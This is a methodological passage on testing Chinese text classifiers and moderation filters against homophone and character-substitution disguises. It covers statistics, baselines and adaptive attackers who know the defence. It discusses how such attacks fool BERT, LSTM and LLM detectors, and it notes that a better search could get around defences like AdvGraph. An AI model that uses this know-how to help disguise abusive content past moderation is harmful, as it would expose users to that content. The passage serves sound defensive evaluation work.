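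Automatic checks are a poor substitute for human readers. Chiang (2023) found that four common word substitution methods often produced words that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning, and that the usual filters missed many of them. Language models may not be reliable judges either. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), many models did little better than chance at judging whether chatbot replies to adversarial prompts were harmful. Neither study tested Chinese homophones, so their error rates may not apply, but their results are a good reason to have Chinese readers check the altered text.

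Readers should check the texts that count as successful attacks rather than a random sample of altered texts. An attack's search stops when the classifier's label changes, so it can favour alterations that change the meaning. If an attack fools the classifier on a share A of the texts and readers confirm the original label for a share v of those, the valid success rate is A × v. Without its similarity filter, the homophone attack by Liu and colleagues fooled BERT on 74% of reviews. The valid rate would be 67% if v were 0.9 and 52% if v were 0.7.

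Small reader checks leave v uncertain. Liu and colleagues had volunteers rate 30 texts per method. Even if all 30 had kept their label, up to about 10% of the attack's other texts might not have. With a 10% failure rate, a sample of 30 would contain no failures about 4% of the time.

### When a useless filter gets a good score

PCR-ToxiCN, the dataset in *Lost in Pronunciation*, contains 250 offensive and 250 inoffensive RedNote comments. The table compares three models against a filter that flags every comment. The last column is calculated from the published error counts.

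| System | Offensive posts caught | Inoffensive posts flagged | Accuracy | F1, "offensive" | Macro-F1, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 250 | 250 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| o3-mini | 136 | 19 | 0.734 | 0.672 | 0.724 |
| QwQ-32B | 143 | 34 | 0.718 | 0.670 | 0.712 |
| GPT-4o | 109 | 6 | 0.706 | 0.597 | 0.683 |

The useless filter has a higher F1 for "offensive" than GPT-4o and nearly the same F1 as o3-mini. This F1 doesn't count inoffensive posts that are correctly left unflagged, so GPT-4o gains little from flagging only six inoffensive posts. The filter scores far below the models on both accuracy and macro-F1.

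The filter's F1 also depends on the mix of posts. If a share p of them is offensive, flagging everything gives a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

A filter that flags every post as offensive has an F1 of 0.667 when half the posts are offensive, 0.947 when 90% are, and 0.020 when 1% are. A published F1 therefore means little without this filter's score on the same posts.

Xiao and colleagues report that GPT-4o, given a Chinese prompt, has a macro-F1 of 0.727 on ToxiCloakCN's altered posts, which use rule-made substitutions. Its macro-F1 on PCR-ToxiCN, which has natural substitutions, is 0.683. The difference of 0.044 could come from the posts or prompts rather than the substitutions. Comparing 0.727 with GPT-4o's F1 of 0.597 on PCR-ToxiCN makes natural substitutions seem much harder, but about two-thirds of that larger gap comes from the choice of measure.

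### How precise a score is

o3-mini caught 136 of the 250 offensive posts, a recall of 0.544. Another 250 posts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. An approximate 95% interval for a proportion p̂ from n posts is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

which here gives 0.544 ± 0.062, or 0.48 to 0.61.

Results for small groups are much less certain. Only 13 of the offensive posts disguise words with digits alone. If a model caught about half of them, the interval for its recall would run from roughly 0.23 to 0.77. A test would need about 1,070 offensive posts to estimate a recall near 0.5 to within three percentage points.

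The interval accounts only for the random selection of posts. It leaves out differences between prompts, variation between runs and disagreement about labels, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Comparing two systems on the same posts

Two systems are better compared by looking at the posts that only one of them gets right than by checking whether their intervals overlap. Some posts are easy for both systems and others are hard for both, and this shared difficulty doesn't help tell them apart.

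With pinyin in the prompt, GPT-4o caught 125 of PCR-ToxiCN's offensive posts, compared with 109 without it, a gain of 6.4 points. If the two results came from separate sets of 250 posts, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −2 to 15 points, so pinyin might not have helped at all. A paired comparison uses the number of posts gained (g) and lost (l):

gain = (g − l)/n ± 1.96 √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n.

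Suppose that adding pinyin corrected GPT-4o's answers on 20 posts and made its answers on 4 others wrong. The interval for the net gain would be 2.6 to 10.2 points, which is good evidence that pinyin helped. If pinyin corrected 56 answers and made 40 wrong, the net gain would be the same, but the interval would run from −1.2 to 14.0 points. *Lost in Pronunciation* gives only the totals, so readers can't tell how strong its evidence for pinyin is. Publishing each model's answer to every post would let others do this calculation.

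The same method works for a single model's answers to original and altered texts. Several altered versions of the same text are not independent evidence. Eight versions each of 100 reviews give less information than one version each of 800 reviews, so the analysis should keep all versions of a review together.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Suppose that a test has N texts with k altered versions each, and that pᵢⱼ is the model's score on version j of text i. Si and colleagues, who collected three typed versions of each text for READIN, report both

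average = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ

and

worst case = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ pᵢⱼ.

The average score estimates how well the model does on a randomly chosen version of a text. The worst-case score uses the model's lowest score across all versions of each text. Adding versions can lower the worst-case score but never raise it, so researchers need to report the number of versions with the score.

In READIN, an older model based on RoBERTa correctly answered an average of 60.8% of mistyped questions about a passage. If its errors on the three mistyped versions of each question had been independent and equally likely for every question, it would have answered all three correctly for only 0.608³, or 22%, of the questions. It did so for 46.7%. Evidently, some questions were harder than others however people mistyped them. An attacker who tries random rewritings therefore gains less from each extra attempt than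 if the attempts were independent.

Testing only random changes can make a vulnerable classifier look safe, because a real attacker may search for changes that fool it. In Wang and Li's experiments, random changes rarely fooled BERT, whereas a directed search reduced its accuracy to zero.

A failed search doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a better search might succeed. Accuracy after an attack is therefore only an upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy under the permitted changes.

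Tests of natural errors need one more figure, the share q of texts that contain such errors. If a model's accuracy is A on clean texts and A' on texts with errors, its overall accuracy is

(1 − q)A + qA'.

The READIN model's accuracy on passage questions fell from 69.8% to 60.8%. If one question in twenty contained errors, roughly the rate estimated for Weibo sentences, overall accuracy would fall by less than half a point. READIN's typists also made far more errors than usual, so the real loss would probably be even smaller.

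### Attackers who know the defence

A test of a defence should let the attacker adapt to it. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know how the detector works, following Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. But defenders often don't know which attack to expect. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of earlier work on many kinds of classifier, found that attacks designed around a particular defence often defeated it.

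*Enhancing Model Robustness By Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge Into Semantic Representation* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2021) tested two defences for Chinese in both ways. Pycorrector is a free spelling corrector. AdvGraph gives the classifier extra vectors based on a graph that links characters that look or sound alike. The table shows the results for an LSTM, a small classifier of a now outdated type.

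| Defence | Accuracy, disguised spam | Accuracy, disguised film reviews | Attack success rate on the two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 62.2% | 76% on both |
| Pycorrector | 74.3% | 71.5% | 72% and 74% |
| AdvGraph | 89.8% | 83.9% | 39% and 40% |

The accuracy columns cover texts that users had already disguised, while the last column shows how often an attack succeeded when its search could query the whole defended system. The corrector raised accuracy on existing disguises by 9 to 13 points but lowered the attack's success rate by only 2 to 4 points. Testing only on a fixed collection would therefore have greatly overstated the corrector's value against an attacker who keeps trying.

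AdvGraph did much better, but it was tested against a general attack program that used only the system's answers. An attacker who knew about the graph could look for changes it doesn't cover, so the 39% and 40% figures may understate the risk.

Research on membership inference, a different kind of attack that tries to find out whether particular data were in a training set, shows how much an attacker's knowledge of a defence can matter. One of the defences tested in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) lowered a standard attack's score to 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the attacker allowed for the defence, the score rose to 0.694.

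*Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (2022) also tests its defence twice, first against an attacker who is unaware of it and then against one who can run it. The paper argues that a website would be unlikely to allow hundreds or thousands of nearly identical queries, so an attacker would need a local copy of the classifier. A test should therefore count queries to the real system separately from queries to a copy.

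People need far fewer queries than most programs to fool a classifier. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers who replaced words in English texts changed a classifier's label about half the time, with an average of 10.9 queries per success. A limit of 100 queries would stop many automatic searches but few of these volunteers, so reporting the success rate after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries is more informative than reporting a single final figure.

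### Which result matters for which system

Search engine users want their queries interpreted correctly, so the most useful figure is the average drop in performance at natural error rates. The test should include phone typing, speech input and regional accents, because a good overall average can hide poor results for some users. When ten speakers with different accents read READIN's texts aloud into speech recognition software, the RoBERTa model identified only 28% of the question pairs that had the same meaning, compared with 43% for the typed versions. The speech versions also had more wrong characters (31% compared with 19%).

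If a site uses a hotel-review classifier only to summarise what guests think, average loss is again the main concern. A few misread complaints among thousands of reviews hardly change the summary, provided that the errors don't all push the rating in the same direction. Homophones that hide 差 could do that, so the test should report errors on positive and negative reviews separately. If the site automatically removes abusive reviews or pays hotels according to their ratings, some people have a reason to search for weaknesses, so the test needs an attacker that searches for them too.

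A moderation system faces people who deliberately disguise their posts from the start, so the success rate of an attacker who knows the defence and has a realistic number of queries matters more than the average performance loss under random substitution. Operators also need to know how many harmless posts the filter flags in the mix of posts they receive, since a filter can resist every disguise by flagging too much. Successful substitutions spread among users, so operators should repeat the test with new ones after each change to the filter.
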